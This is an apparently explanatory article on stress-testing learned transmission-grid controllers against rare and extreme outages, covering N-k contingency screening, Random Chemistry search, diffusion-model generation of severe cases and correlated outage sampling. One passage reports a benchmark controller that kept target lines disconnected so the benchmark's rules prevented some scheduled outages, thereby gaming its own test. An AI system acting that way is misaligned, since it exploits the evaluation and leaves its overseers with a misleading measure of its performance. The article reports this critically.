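# Generating rare and extreme contingencies to stress-test learned grid controllers

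## How a learned grid controller is tested against outages

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power plants to the towns and factories that use it. When a component fails, for example when lightning hits a line, the power that flowed through it shifts at once to other paths and may overload them. Engineers call the unplanned loss of one or more components (lines, transformers, generators or large loads) a contingency, and they simulate contingencies to find out which ones their grid can withstand.

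A learned grid controller is a control policy, trained on data or in simulation, that maps grid measurements to actions such as opening a line or moving generation from one plant to another. Nobody wrote its rules by hand, so an engineer cannot inspect them to predict what it will do after an outage unlike any in its training data. Testers have to expose it to such outages and observe how it responds. Many of the outages that matter most have happened once or never, so testers simulate them.

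### The operator's job and the controller's part in it

A transmission system operator runs a transmission grid. Its control room must keep generation equal to consumption from second to second, or the frequency drifts from its nominal value (50 hertz in Europe). It must also keep the voltage at every substation within a band and the current on every line below a limit. Current heats the conductor, and a hot line sags until protection equipment eventually disconnects it. Heating is gradual, so the operator has some time to respond. The European Commission's regulation on transmission system operation permits temporary overloads after an outage if the operator has prepared a remedy that works within the permitted time. Operators must also simulate their list of contingencies at least once every 15 minutes.

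One such remedy is redispatch, in which the operator orders one power plant to produce less and another, on the far side of the congested line, to produce more. Redispatch costs money. Line switching is nearly free, but its effect is less obvious. Suppose 270 MW has to get from A to C, over a direct line and a detour through B, and all three lines have the same impedance. The direct path has half the impedance of the detour, so it takes two thirds of the power, 180 MW. If the direct line can carry only 160 MW while the lines through B can carry 300 MW each, disconnecting the direct line removes the overload because all 270 MW then goes through B, but it leaves no spare path between A and C.

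Switching needs only the circuit breakers that a grid already has (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026, *Power Grid Topology Control*), and a single switch can shift flows across the whole network. Choosing a switch is hard because there are so many options. In the usual research models, a substation has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and loads connect, and a controller can assign each of these elements to either one. N elements allow up to 2^N arrangements (*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), so ten elements at one substation allow up to 1,024.

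The main attraction of a trained policy is that it can choose quickly among many possible actions. One common research grid has 14 substations and 20 lines. In the version used in *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), the controller receives 538 numbers every five minutes, including each generator's output, each line's loading, how long any overload has lasted, and which busbar each element connects to. It responds with one of 273 actions: 178 busbar reassignments, 40 line openings and closings, 24 redispatch orders, 30 limits on renewable output, and doing nothing.

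Grid operators in late 2026 mostly use AI for advice. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes software at the Dutch operator TenneT that proposes switching plans for the next day and leaves the choice to a human; it relies on optimisation, not on a trained policy. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a late-2025 review by Britain's National Energy System Operator, found switching tools live at 13 operators but confined to test environments or limited control-room support, with only a handful of operators in the early stages of machine learning. Khan (2026), chief strategy officer of the US operator PJM, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". The Swiss operator Swissgrid does use AI for direct control, but for a narrower job that does not include switching lines. It brought its Optimizer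 Autopilot into operation between January and May 2025. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* explains that the system predicts the imbalance between generation and consumption and activates balancing energy fully automatically, while staff regularly check the results. Swissgrid credits it with savings of tens of millions of francs.

### N-1 and N-k on a grid with three lines

Three identical parallel lines carry a total of 300 MW from a generating region to a city. Each carries 100 MW and has a limit of 160 MW. If one line fails, the other two carry 150 MW each, which is within their limits. If two fail, the last line carries 300 MW, nearly twice its limit. Unless somebody acts quickly, it will trip too and the city will lose power.

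A grid is N-1 secure if it stays within its limits after losing any one of its N components. N-k refers to the simultaneous or near-simultaneous loss of k components. Counting only the lines, this grid passes N-1 and fails all three of its N-2 cases. European law also distinguishes simultaneous losses by cause. The European Commission calls them an exceptional contingency if they have a common cause and an out-of-range contingency if they don't.

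Suppose the city's demand grows to 330 MW. Each line carries 110 MW, but if one is lost, the remaining lines carry 165 MW each, 5 MW over their limit. The grid is no longer N-1 secure without corrective action. But if a power plant in the city can raise its output by 10 MW before the overloaded lines trip, while a plant at the other end lowers its output by the same amount, the flow falls to 320 MW and each remaining line is exactly at its limit. Engineers call a grid N-1 secure with corrective action if, for every contingency on the list, at least one quick action (including doing nothing) leaves the grid within limits. The European Commission's definition of the normal state counts remedial actions in the same way. If flows are within limits now but some listed contingency has no adequate remedy, the grid is in the alert state.

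The definition requires only that a good action exists, so a test has to determine whether a particular controller will choose it.

The duration of an outage also makes testing harder. *Opponent Modeling*, part of the documentation for Grid2Op, a simulator common in this research, illustrates this with storage. Suppose the extra 10 MW in the city comes from a 20 MWh battery, which can supply it for two hours. If the line stays out for four hours, the overload returns when the battery runs out. Checking separate snapshots, each with a full battery, would not reveal this, because a charged battery can always cover the next five minutes.

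### Running a scenario in closed loop

Testers run the controller in closed-loop simulations, where its actions change what happens next. They first choose a scenario, which consists of an operating point (the demand, generation, topology and voltages before anything goes wrong), one or more outages, and the load and weather that follow. The simulator then advances in steps, often of five minutes. At each step it sends measurements to the controller, applies the action the controller returns, updates demand and renewable output, applies any outages scheduled for that step, and computes the new flows.

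Simulated protection can also disconnect lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses a 118-node benchmark in which a line trips once it has been overloaded for more than a set number of consecutive steps, or immediately if its loading passes a higher threshold. A slow or poor response to one outage can therefore cause another.

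The controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues follows no learned rule (it simulates candidate actions ten minutes ahead and picks the best), but it shows that a controller can influence its own test. The benchmark disconnects lines at random, and it aborts an attempt if any line on a region's target list is already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region, which prevented some of the outages. On a real grid, lightning can strike a line even if another is already out of service. A controller's actions should affect which outages occur only through the physics of the grid, not through the rules of the benchmark.

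### What the simulator computes

AC power flow is the full set of nonlinear equations for a grid in steady operation. Given what each generator injects and each load draws, a solver finds the magnitude and angle of the voltage at every node. These voltages determine the active power on each line, which does the useful work, and the reactive power, which flows back and forth and supports the voltage. Solvers start from a guess and improve it step by step, but sometimes they find no solution. The grid may have no workable steady state, or the solver may have failed to converge on one that exists. A benchmark that ends the run as a failure in either case can therefore count a solver error as a blackout.

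DC power flow, despite its name, is an approximation for the same alternating-current grid. It ignores reactive power, voltage variation and losses, and what remains is linear. The effect of losing line e on the flow f of another line ℓ then takes one multiplication:

new flow on ℓ = f_ℓ + L × f_e

where L is the share of the lost line's flow that ℓ picks up. In the three-line grid L is one half, so each survivor goes from 100 to 100 + ½ × 100 = 150 MW. NESO puts AC at 18 times slower than DC on a network the size of its own, and the DC results typically within 1 or 2 percent of AC, with errors of up to about 25 percent. Those large errors matter a good deal here. NESO warns of systematic misestimates in stressed conditions, when voltages leave their nominal values, and a stress test consists of little else. TenneT's tool uses a sensible compromise: DC to sift through a very large number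 of cases, AC to check the few that remain.

Both kinds of power flow describe a grid that has already settled. To find out whether it settles after a fault, engineers use time-domain simulation, which models generator rotors, voltage regulators and power electronics over the following seconds, in time steps that can be as short as milliseconds. The simulation can show whether the generators stay synchronized and whether frequency and voltage recover. In the three-line grid, a short circuit can throw the generators out of synchronism if the breakers take too long to isolate it, even though the two surviving lines have ample room for 150 MW each. A benchmark that computes only a steady power flow every five minutes leaves out these dynamics, so a controller with a perfect score has been tested against overloads and slow decline but not against fast instability.

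### Whether, how badly and how often

Showing that a failure exists, measuring its severity, and estimating its probability require different evidence, but the three are easy to confuse.

A single simulation, such as one that removes two of the three lines, can prove that a failure exists. Proving that none exists is much harder because the tester must cover every case in the stated range, and a search that finds no failures may have missed the cases that cause them.

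Severity is a numerical measure of how bad the outcome is, such as the worst overload or the load lost. On the three-line grid after a double outage, the worst loading is 300/160, or 188 percent. The load lost depends on how the controller responds. A controller that can disconnect customers keeps 160 MW supplied if it sheds the other 140 MW in time, but loses all 300 MW if it acts too late. Severity therefore depends on both the outage and the controller.

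To estimate the probability of failure, the tester also needs a scenario distribution, which is the probability law used to draw or weight the test scenarios. Suppose each of the three lines is out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least two out at once is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. If ice storms also take down two lines together 0.1 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 13 in 10,000, though the grid, the controller and the failure are the same. A failure probability therefore means little unless its author states the distribution behind it, and estimating it from a finite number of simulations adds statistical uncertainty.

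### Conditions that history does not contain

The obvious source for a scenario distribution is the historical record, and a condition can be missing from that record for quite different reasons.

An extreme contingency may be a familiar type of event that is larger than any on record, such as a windstorm stronger than any yet measured. That storm would push on towers in the same way as weaker ones, so a tester can extrapolate from them. The extrapolation is risky because there are no data on the storms that would do the most damage.

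A rare contingency may be a new combination of known events. Heat waves, windless evenings and transformer failures each appear many times in the records, but perhaps never on the same day. A tester can combine them in simulation without inventing new physics. However, the records do not show how often the combination should occur, and multiplying the separate frequencies gives the wrong answer if heat makes transformers more likely to fail.

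Or it may involve a mechanism that the equipment of the time could not produce, as data centres now do. A contributed article in the trade magazine POWER (2026) describes them as behaving nothing like the passive load for which the reliability rules were built. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 PJM and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation each took proposals on computational loads to the US federal energy regulator, amid concern about the stability of the grid when such loads transfer away from it. Suppose 100 of the city's 300 MW is a data centre that switches to its own backup supply when a fault disturbs the voltage. The loss of one line now leaves only 100 MW on each surviving line, but the generators are suddenly producing 100 MW too much and the frequency rises. Resampling from decades without such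 loads will not generate this event unless somebody first writes the behaviour into the simulator.

Learned controllers are vulnerable to all of these gaps. NESO lists wider error ranges on unseen data and fragility to changes in the network among the drawbacks of machine learning for this job. Holding back part of a data set for testing does not solve the problem. For example, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) uses 100 episodes of up to three weeks each for its closed-loop evaluation. None of them are in the training set, but the training and test episodes come from the same collection of 1,004. A good score on such a test is evidence that the controller copes with more weeks like the ones it trained on.

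## Enumerating and ranking combinations of outages

Planners can simulate each single outage to find dangerous contingencies that the records lack, but the number of combinations grows very fast as more components fail together. A widely used model of the Polish grid has 2,896 branches (lines and transformers), which form 2,896 × 2,895 / 2 = 4.19 million pairs and about 4.04 billion triples. At one millisecond per simulation, the pairs take 70 minutes, the triples 47 days and the sets of four about 93 years. The results also hold for only one operating point, and a real grid passes through thousands of others in 47 days. Planners and researchers therefore simulate a selection of combinations, and the value of a passed test depends on how they made that selection.

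### Which combinations planners have to study

In North America the minimum selection comes from NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a mandatory standard with the number TPL-001. The version in force since July 2023 defines seven categories of outage that a planned grid must withstand:

| Category | What the planner simulates |
|---|---|
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, shunt device or pole of a DC link |
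| P2 | A line section that opens without a fault, or a fault in a busbar section or breaker |
| P3 | Loss of a generator and then, after the operator has adjusted the grid, of another component |
| P4 | A fault and a stuck breaker, so that more components go out |
| P5 | A fault and the failure of a protection component that has no backup |
| P6 | Loss of two components other than generators, with adjustments in between |
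| P7 | Loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of a whole two-pole DC link |

A planner whose grid fails one of these tests has to write a plan to correct the failure. PJM (2025), for example, recommended about $2.4 million of substation upgrades to correct P5 violations.

NERC classifies more drastic outages as extreme events. These events include the loss of two components with no time to adjust the grid in between, of every line on one right-of-way, of a whole substation, or of two power stations that depend on the same gas pipeline. Planners have to study these events but don't have to make the grid withstand them. If a simulation shows a cascade, they only have to evaluate ways of making it less likely or less harmful. The double outage on the three-line grid is an extreme event unless the two lines share towers or the operator has time to act between the losses.

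Planners don't simulate every case in each category. NERC asks them to pick the events they expect to have the more severe impacts and to keep a written rationale. Zhou, Dobson and Wang (2022) write in *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs* that the industry chooses multiple contingencies largely by impact or engineering judgment, and seldom by frequency.

The standard's successor, TPL-001-6, passed its industry ballot in May 2026 with 82.6 percent approval, according to New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). The revision responds to a federal order about solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics. NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives 4 November 2026 as the deadline for filing the revision with the regulator.

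### How one outage shifts the flow on the other lines

Most quick screening methods use line outage distribution factors. Each factor L is the share of a lost line's flow that another line picks up, and it is derived from the linear DC power flow equations.

Suppose somebody injects 1 MW at the start of line e and withdraws it at the end. Let H_ℓe be the part of that megawatt that flows through line ℓ, and H_ee the part that flows through e itself. Now leave line e in place, but inject an extra t MW at its start and withdraw t MW at its end, with t chosen so that line e carries exactly t:

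f_e + H_ee × t = t, which gives t = f_e / (1 − H_ee)

Line e now carries only the extra power, from the point of injection to the point of withdrawal. The rest of the grid exchanges nothing with it, just as if the line were gone. The flow on line ℓ has changed by H_ℓe × t, so

L = H_ℓe / (1 − H_ee)

On the three-line grid, each line carries a third of any extra megawatt, so L = (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.5. If line e is the only connection between two parts of a grid, H_ee is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so it can't be used for these outages, which are often the dangerous ones.

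Adding the effects of two single outages can underestimate the flow after a double outage. On the three-line grid, line 3 starts at 100 MW, and losing either line 1 or line 2 adds 50 MW to it. The sum for losing both is 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 MW, but the true flow is 300 MW because line 3 is the only path left. The sum is too low because each single-outage calculation assigns 50 MW to a line that the other outage removes.

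The correct calculation includes the flow that each lost line shifts onto the other. Let F₁ and F₂ be the total flows, in MW, shifted off lines 1 and 2. Then F₁ = 100 + 0.5 F₂ and F₂ = 100 + 0.5 F₁, so both are 200 MW. Line 3 picks up half of each and ends up carrying 300 MW. Eppstein and Hines (2012), in *A “Random Chemistry” Algorithm for Identifying Multiple Contingencies that Initiate Cascading Failure*, applied the same pair of equations to all 4.19 million pairs in the Polish model.

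Even that is often unnecessary. Kaplunovich and Turitsyn (2013), in *Fast selection of N-2 contingencies for online security assessment*, call the missing 100 MW interference and put an upper bound on it. They also compute the largest effect that losing each component has on any line. If the largest effects of both components plus the bound on interference fit within the spare capacity, the pair is safe and there is no need to compute its flows. On a Polish model with 3,269 lines, a few rounds of this filtering cut 5.34 million line pairs to 5,750 candidates. Unlike most screening methods, the filter is guaranteed not to miss a dangerous pair within the DC approximation.

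The pruning works so well because a grid in normal operation has spare capacity. In a version for pairs of generators, one round left 189 candidates out of 20,706. When Kaplunovich and Turitsyn raised the load by 10 percent, it left 6,270, of which 5,492 did overload a line, nearly always the same one. Stress tests concentrate on heavily loaded grids like this, so pruning should remove far fewer candidates there.

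### Ranking by a performance index

The oldest shortcut gives each contingency a score and simulates only the top of the ranking. A common score is the performance index:

PI = Σ wᵢ × (flow on line i after the outage / limit of line i)²

where wᵢ is the weight of line i. The sum can hide a single overload behind many comfortable lines, an error that engineers call masking. Take ten lines with equal weights. Outage A leaves one line at 120 percent of its limit and nine at 30 percent, for a score of 1.44 + 9 × 0.09 = 2.25. Outage B leaves all ten at 60 percent, for a score of 3.6. B ranks higher although it overloads nothing. Replacing the square by a tenth power puts A back on top (6.2 against 0.06), but no exponent helps if the predicted flows are wrong or missing.

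Eppstein and Hines measured how many dangerous pairs such rankings miss. They ran a DC cascade simulator on the Polish model and counted a contingency as a system failure if it cut at least a tenth of the nodes off from the main grid. A strict threshold on the index shrank the search by three orders of magnitude but discarded 42 percent of the pairs that cause system failure. A looser threshold discarded only 4 percent of them but left 9 percent of all pairs to simulate. Checking for predicted overloads did no better. It flagged 186,428 pairs, of which only 220 led to system failure. It missed another 116 dangerous pairs because they split the grid, and the distribution factors return no value in that case.

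Ignoring lightly loaded branches is also risky, because losing a small line can be harmless on its own but matter a lot once a large line is out. A tester who dropped every branch that carried less than 50 MW before the outage would have missed 12 percent of the dangerous pairs, 49 percent of the dangerous triples that Eppstein and Hines found, and 83 percent of the sets of five.

Commercial packages can make a related error. According to Zhou and colleagues, programs such as TRELSS and PSSE rank the single outages, remove one component, rank the outages in the remaining system, and order the pairs by the rank of the first loss and then of the second. Two components that each look harmless alone will therefore rank low as a pair, even if losing both would be severe.

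### Searching for the worst case

Optimisation replaces the ranking with a direct search for the most harmful set of k outages. The usual formulation has two levels, hence the name bilevel:

maximise over sets of k outages [ minimise over the operator's responses (load lost) ]

The outer problem picks the outages, with one yes-or-no variable per component, and the inner problem finds the best response to them. On the three-line grid with k = 2, the best response to any choice is to shed 140 MW, so the worst case is 140 MW.

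The inner minimum assumes a perfect operator, so it gives only a lower bound on the damage those outages would cause under a learned controller. The controller may do much worse, and its own worst case may be a different set of outages that a perfect operator would handle easily. A learned opponent trained against the actual controller avoids this assumption. Zhou and colleagues also find optimisation too slow to produce the large collection of contingencies that a tester usually wants.

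The Random Chemistry algorithm of Eppstein and Hines produces such collections. It goes from large sets to small ones:

1. Draw 80 branches at random and simulate losing them all at once. If 20 such draws cause no system failure, double the number of branches. Finding a large set that brings the grid down is easy.
2. Draw a random half of that set and simulate it. If the grid survives, draw another half, up to 20 times. As soon as a half causes failure, keep it and halve again. Below about 20 branches, remove a third at a time instead, until five are left. If 20 draws in a row fail to bring the grid down, start again from step 1.
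3. Try removing the remaining branches one by one, until every outage left in the set is necessary for the failure.

The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of branches. In the Polish model, finding a dangerous pair took about 151 simulations on average, and finding a dangerous triple took about 251. Random search would have needed about 12,500 and 150,000, respectively. Eppstein and Hines found 148,243 minimal sets of two to five branches.

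Clarfeld and Eppstein (2019), in *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs*, point out that this is a form of group testing, like pooling blood samples. They note that it relies on the tendency of grids to cascade under most larger sets of outages that contain a set already known to cause a cascade. A learned controller could weaken this tendency, because it might respond badly to two outages but happen to respond well to the same two plus a third. The algorithm would still run with a controller inside the simulator, since it needs only a yes or no from each run, but its speed and coverage would need to be tested again.

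How often a search finds the same dangerous sets again gives a rough measure of how many it has missed. If the search is equally likely to hit each dangerous set of a given size, and only one find in ten is new, it has found about nine tenths of them. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, fitted a curve to the rate of new finds. In three separate runs, their estimate of the number of dangerous pairs converged on the number that an exhaustive search confirmed. For sets of four and five, most finds in the original study were still new when it ended, so the number still missing is unknown.

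### Simulating every pair on a supercomputer

With enough hardware, one can skip the screening, at least for pairs of outages. Gràcia-Calvo, Rossi and colleagues (2025) did this in *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* for a 118-node test grid with 239 lines, transformers and generators. For each case, they computed an AC optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest redispatch that respects the limits, then checked whether the grid had split and whether small oscillations would die out. The 57,122 cases, which include each pair in both orders, took about five hours on 384 processor cores. They classed 9.85 percent of the cases as failures.

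At the same rate, the pairs in the Polish model would take about 15 days and the triples 40 years, even if each case took no longer on the larger grid. Computing power has made exhaustive N-2 studies practical for medium-sized grids, but not exhaustive N-3 studies.

This study's ranking of components is much less convincing than its simulations. The risk index for component i is the sum of λᵢλⱼ over every severe pair that includes i, plus its failure rate λᵢ if its loss alone is severe. Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues assume that each line fails once in 20 years on average, so no line can take part in more than about 0.05 failures a year. Yet they read the top lines' scores of about 1.47 as almost one and a half severe system failures a year. The product of two yearly rates leaves out how long an outage lasts. The score of 1.472 is also exactly what the formula gives for a line if every pair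 that includes it is severe and counts twice. One would expect all those pairs to be severe if losing the line alone splits the grid, so the top of the ranking may consist of plain N-1 failures.

### Generating severe outages with a diffusion model

In *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies*, Mai, Xiao and Weng (2026) train a model to propose severe combinations of outages without scoring all the others.

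Mai and colleagues run AC power flow for many operating points, both with the grid intact and with each line out in turn. They define the severity of a case as the largest change in flow on any line plus the largest deviation of any voltage from nominal. They then train a graph neural network, a model whose calculations follow the connections of the grid, to predict severity from these cases. The training data include no multiple outages. They use the trained network to score large numbers of random multiple outages, then run AC power flow on those with the highest scores.

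The selected cases become training data for a diffusion model, with severe cases weighted more heavily. The program adds random noise to a list of zeros and ones that marks which components are out, and the model learns to remove the noise, given the operating point. To propose a new contingency, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, while the graph network steers each step towards higher predicted severity. The program then marks the k largest entries as outages and computes the actual severity with AC power flow.

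The tests cover standard grids with 14, 39, 57 and 118 nodes, with 2 to 15 simultaneous outages and 200 operating points per grid. On the 118-node grid, the 50 most severe of 200 generated cases had an average severity of about 430, against 250 for random sampling, and the averages over all converged cases were 310 and 130. On the 39-node grid, the gain was smaller for the most severe cases (720 against 620) but larger overall (620 against 400). The generator also concentrated more on severe cases than the graph network alone or two other kinds of generative model did.

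The generator clearly finds larger disturbances than chance does, but it is harder to tell whether they are more dangerous. The index measures changes in flow rather than overloads, so an extra 100 MW scores the same on a line at half capacity as on one at full capacity. A voltage 10 percent below nominal would worry any operator, yet it adds only 0.1 to a score in the hundreds. The curves for the 118-node grid also pool cases with 2 to 15 outages, so part of the gain could come from proposing more outages at a time.

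Another weak point is that the graph network is trained only on single outages, which contain no direct information on how two outages interact. On the three-line grid, that interaction accounts for half of the added flow. Mai and colleagues themselves note that N-1 knowledge alone is not enough. Yet the network selects which combinations get an AC simulation, so the generator may miss a pair that is dangerous only through its interaction.

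The generator finished much sooner than the exhaustive calculation because it produced far fewer cases. For sets of six outages on the 39-node grid, the exhaustive calculation took 197 minutes and covered every combination, about 9.4 million for a grid with 46 branches. The generator took 0.009 minutes, a ratio of nearly 22,000, but produced only 200 cases. Per case it was slower, at 2.7 milliseconds against 1.3. Drawing 200 cases at random would have been just as fast, so comparing the severity of the cases is more informative than comparing runtimes.

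### Two guarantees that fall short

Mai and colleagues also offer a rule for how many cases to generate. If each one is severe with probability at least p, then the chance that B independent cases contain no severe one is at most (1 − p)^B. To keep that chance below a tolerance δ, one needs

B ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − p)

With p = 5 percent and δ = 1 percent, 90 cases are enough, provided that the estimate of p also holds for today's operating point. But the rule guarantees only at least one severe case, and an operator who wants to avoid missing severe events needs to find all of them. A generator that repeatedly produced the same severe contingency would satisfy the rule.

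Suppose there are 100 severe contingencies and the generator has a 0.05 percent chance of producing each one on any draw. Ninety draws will contain four or five of them on average. Finding all 100 with 99 percent confidence takes about 18,400 draws, according to a standard bound. It takes more if the generator produces some severe contingencies more often than others.

The other guarantee, Theorem 1, is wrong as printed. It concerns the share of m generated cases that fall in the most severe fraction δ of the true distribution (δ is now a tail, not a tolerance). It puts the probability that this share is at least 1 − η at no less than

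1 − exp(−η² × m × (δ − √(ε/2)) / 2)

where ε measures how far the generator departs from the true distribution. Take a perfect generator, so ε = 0, with a top 1 percent tail, 10,000 cases and η = 0.5. The exponent is −12.5, and the theorem makes it all but certain that at least half of the cases are severe. But a perfect copy of the true distribution produces severe cases 1 percent of the time, or about 100 in 10,000.

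The last step of the proof contains a slip. If each case is severe with probability q, the Chernoff bound (a standard limit on how far a count falls below its average) applies to the event that fewer than (1 − η)mq cases are severe, but Mai and colleagues write (1 − η)m, omitting the q. The corrected theorem guarantees at least 50 severe cases in the example. This is not very useful, since the 50 may include repeats and a perfect generator in this sense does no better than sampling from the true distribution. The method is valuable only because it departs from that distribution, but the guarantee holds only for small departures. With a 1 percent tail, it vanishes once ε reaches 0.0002.

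The generator is still a good source of hard cases, with measured gains over random sampling, but testers should not assume that its list is complete.

### When the power flow does not converge

The solver found no AC solution for about 13 percent of the generated cases. Mai and colleagues give these cases a very high severity when labeling their data but leave them out of the severity curves. Either choice is defensible, because a failure to converge can mean different things.

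When an AC power flow fails to converge, it can mean that the grid has no steady state. Suppose three identical lines together can deliver at most 750 MW to a city before its voltage collapses. A single line has three times their combined impedance, so it can deliver only 250 MW. If two lines fail while demand is 300 MW, the AC equations have no solution. DC power flow still returns 300 MW on the last line, because it ignores voltage.

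The solver may also fail even when a solution exists. Tran, Muknahallipatna and colleagues (2025), in *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening*, explain that the usual approach, Newton's method, breaks down near the voltage stability limit, where it has to invert a matrix that no longer has an inverse. They instead use continuation power flow, which starts from an easily solved case and raises the load in small steps. An added equation keeps the matrix invertible, so the method can follow the solution up to the limit and past it. If the load reaches its actual level before the limit, a steady state exists and the original failure was numerical.

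The model may also be at fault when a case does not converge. Solvers designate one node, the slack bus, to absorb any mismatch between generation and consumption. Gràcia-Calvo and colleagues trace most of their about 1,390 cases with numerical errors or no convergence to a slack bus that the outage had cut off. Choosing another slack bus might have solved these cases. They classify any case without convergence as severe, so the slack bus problem could account for up to a quarter of their failures.

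Testers should therefore report such cases separately and retry them with another starting point, another slack bus or a continuation method. Otherwise a search that rewards severity will select outages that only make the solver fail, along with outages that harm the grid.

### What a passed list shows about a controller

All of these methods, as their developers used them, test the grid rather than a controller. They assume that after the outage either nobody acts or, as in optimal power flow and bilevel search, somebody acts perfectly.

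Suppose the three-line grid has passed its N-1 list with 300 MW flowing. A learned controller then opens one line, perhaps because training rewarded that action. The other two lines carry 150 MW each, within their limits of 160 MW, but the next outage would put all 300 MW on the last line and overload it. The N-1 list was checked with three lines in service, so the result no longer applies once the controller has opened one. The controller could also cause this overload after an outage by opening a second line, even though the two remaining lines could have carried the flow.

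Where the list shows a failure without action, it contains no evidence on whether the controller would have prevented it.

NERC requires planners to simulate the automatic devices that regulate flows and voltages, such as phase-shifting transformers and switched capacitors. A learned controller that acted without an operator would seem to be one of these devices, though the standard does not mention learned controllers. If including the controller turns each case into a two-hour simulation with a decision every five minutes, each case needs at least 24 power flows instead of one, and running all pairs in the Polish model takes at least 28 hours instead of 70 minutes.

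Eppstein and Hines suggest an approach that takes less computation: using their collections of dangerous contingencies as test cases for control systems. These cases are a good test of whether a controller can rescue a grid in trouble. However, they cannot be used to find outages that the grid would survive by itself but that the controller turns into a blackout, because the screening has removed those outages as safe.

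## Outages that share a cause

A single stuck breaker can take out two lines that meet at one substation, while losing two lines at opposite ends of a country usually takes a coincidence. A list of all pairs doesn't distinguish between these cases. To turn the list into a scenario distribution, a tester has to know which components tend to fail together and how often. The easiest approach is to assume that components fail independently, but the resulting probabilities for large outages can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

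Suppose a region has 100 equal generating units, each out of service 5 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that 20 or more are out in a given hour is the sum of

C(100, j) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(100 − j)

over j from 20 to 100, where C(100, j) is the number of ways to pick j units out of 100. The sum is about 1 in 10 million, or one hour in roughly 1,100 years.

Now suppose that in a second region, 1 percent of hours are bitterly cold, and each unit's outage rate is 25 percent in those hours and 4.8 percent in all others, so the average is still 5 percent. The chance of losing 20 or more units is 90 percent in a cold hour, and therefore about 0.9 percent over all hours, or 79 hours a year. A planner who knows only each unit's average outage rate cannot tell the two regions apart, although the large outage is more than 80,000 times as likely in the second. The units in the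 second region don't affect each other and are linked only by the weather they share.

### Lines that meet at a substation

Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly line outages cluster in 19 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the US Pacific Northwest. They counted lines that tripped within the same minute at the start of an event as one multiple outage. The first 14 years contain 392 double and 127 triple outages on a network of 528 lines:

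| Pattern of lost lines | Possible cases | Share of possible cases | Recorded outages | Share of recorded outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines that share a substation | 2,116 | 1.5% | 317 | 81% |
| Two lines that do not | 137,012 | 98.5% | 75 | 19% |
| Three lines at one substation | 4,653 | 0.02% | 74 | 58% |
| Three lines in a row | 7,519 | 0.03% | 18 | 14% |
| Three lines in a triangle | 62 | under 0.001% | 3 | 2% |
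| Two connected lines and one elsewhere | 1,083,833 | 4.4% | 31 | 24% |
| Three separate lines | 23,297,709 | 96% | 1 | 1% |

On average, a pair of lines that shared a substation was about 270 times as likely to fail together as a pair that did not. Zhou and colleagues call a pattern a contingency motif if it occurs significantly more than ten times as often as it would if all sets of k lines were equally likely to fail. Several mechanisms can produce the most common motif, including a stuck breaker, a fault on a shared busbar, and backup protection that disconnects more than it should. The records don't show which mechanism caused the outages, but sampling doesn't require knowing it.

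The motif also covers outages that have never happened. With 317 recorded outages spread over 2,116 pairs, at least 1,799 of those pairs never failed together in the 14 years. A tester who only replayed the records would leave all of them out. Zhou and colleagues instead assume that cases with the same pattern are equally likely, and draw test cases as follows:

1. Draw the number of lost lines: two with probability 0.72, three with 0.24, four with 0.04.
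2. Draw a pattern in proportion to how often it occurred among outages of that size.
3. If the pattern contains lines that don't touch, draw the distance between them from the recorded distances.
4. Pick at random a set of lines that fits.

They then checked the sampled list against the last five years of records. A list of 10,000 sampled cases contained 82 percent of the multiple outages in those years, compared with 10 percent for 10,000 cases drawn without regard to pattern. The first 3,000 sampled cases covered about 70 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same number drawn without regard to pattern. A tester who prefers a fixed list can simulate every pair and triple at a single substation plus every triangle, a total of 6,831 cases that cover 78 percent. The method worked nearly as well on records from New York's grid operator, where 10,000 sampled cases covered 74 percent. Those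 records included 1,695 lines, with ten years of data used for fitting and two for testing.

The frequencies also turn test results into a probability. Of all multiple outages in the Bonneville model, 58.3 percent are pairs at one substation, 14 percent are triples at one substation, 0.6 percent are triangles and 27.1 percent are anything else. If a controller fails in 1, 10, 20 and 2 percent of simulated cases from these groups, its failure probability per multiple outage is

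0.583 × 0.01 + 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.006 × 0.20 + 0.271 × 0.02 = 2.6 percent.

More than half of this comes from the triples, so a tester should simulate them at a higher rate than they occur.

Coverage of later years is a fair test of whether the patterns persist, but those years came from the same grid with the same hazards. Zhou and colleagues warn that terrorism, war and solar storms can produce quite different patterns, and that earthquakes tend to disable unusually many lines in one area within a minute. They suggest a separate contingency list for each of these hazards. They also leave out sets of more than four lines, because the records contain too few such sets to analyse.

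Another gap is that their network merges parallel lines between the same two substations into one. The three-line grid from earlier examples would become a single line, and its dangerous double outage would not exist. Circuits on shared towers are a standard planning case, so a tester has to add them by hand.

### Correlation that fades with distance

Researchers often lack records of joint failures and have to assume a correlation. In *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019) used a copula to calculate how much this assumption matters. A copula is a function that combines the separate probability distributions of several quantities into one joint distribution.

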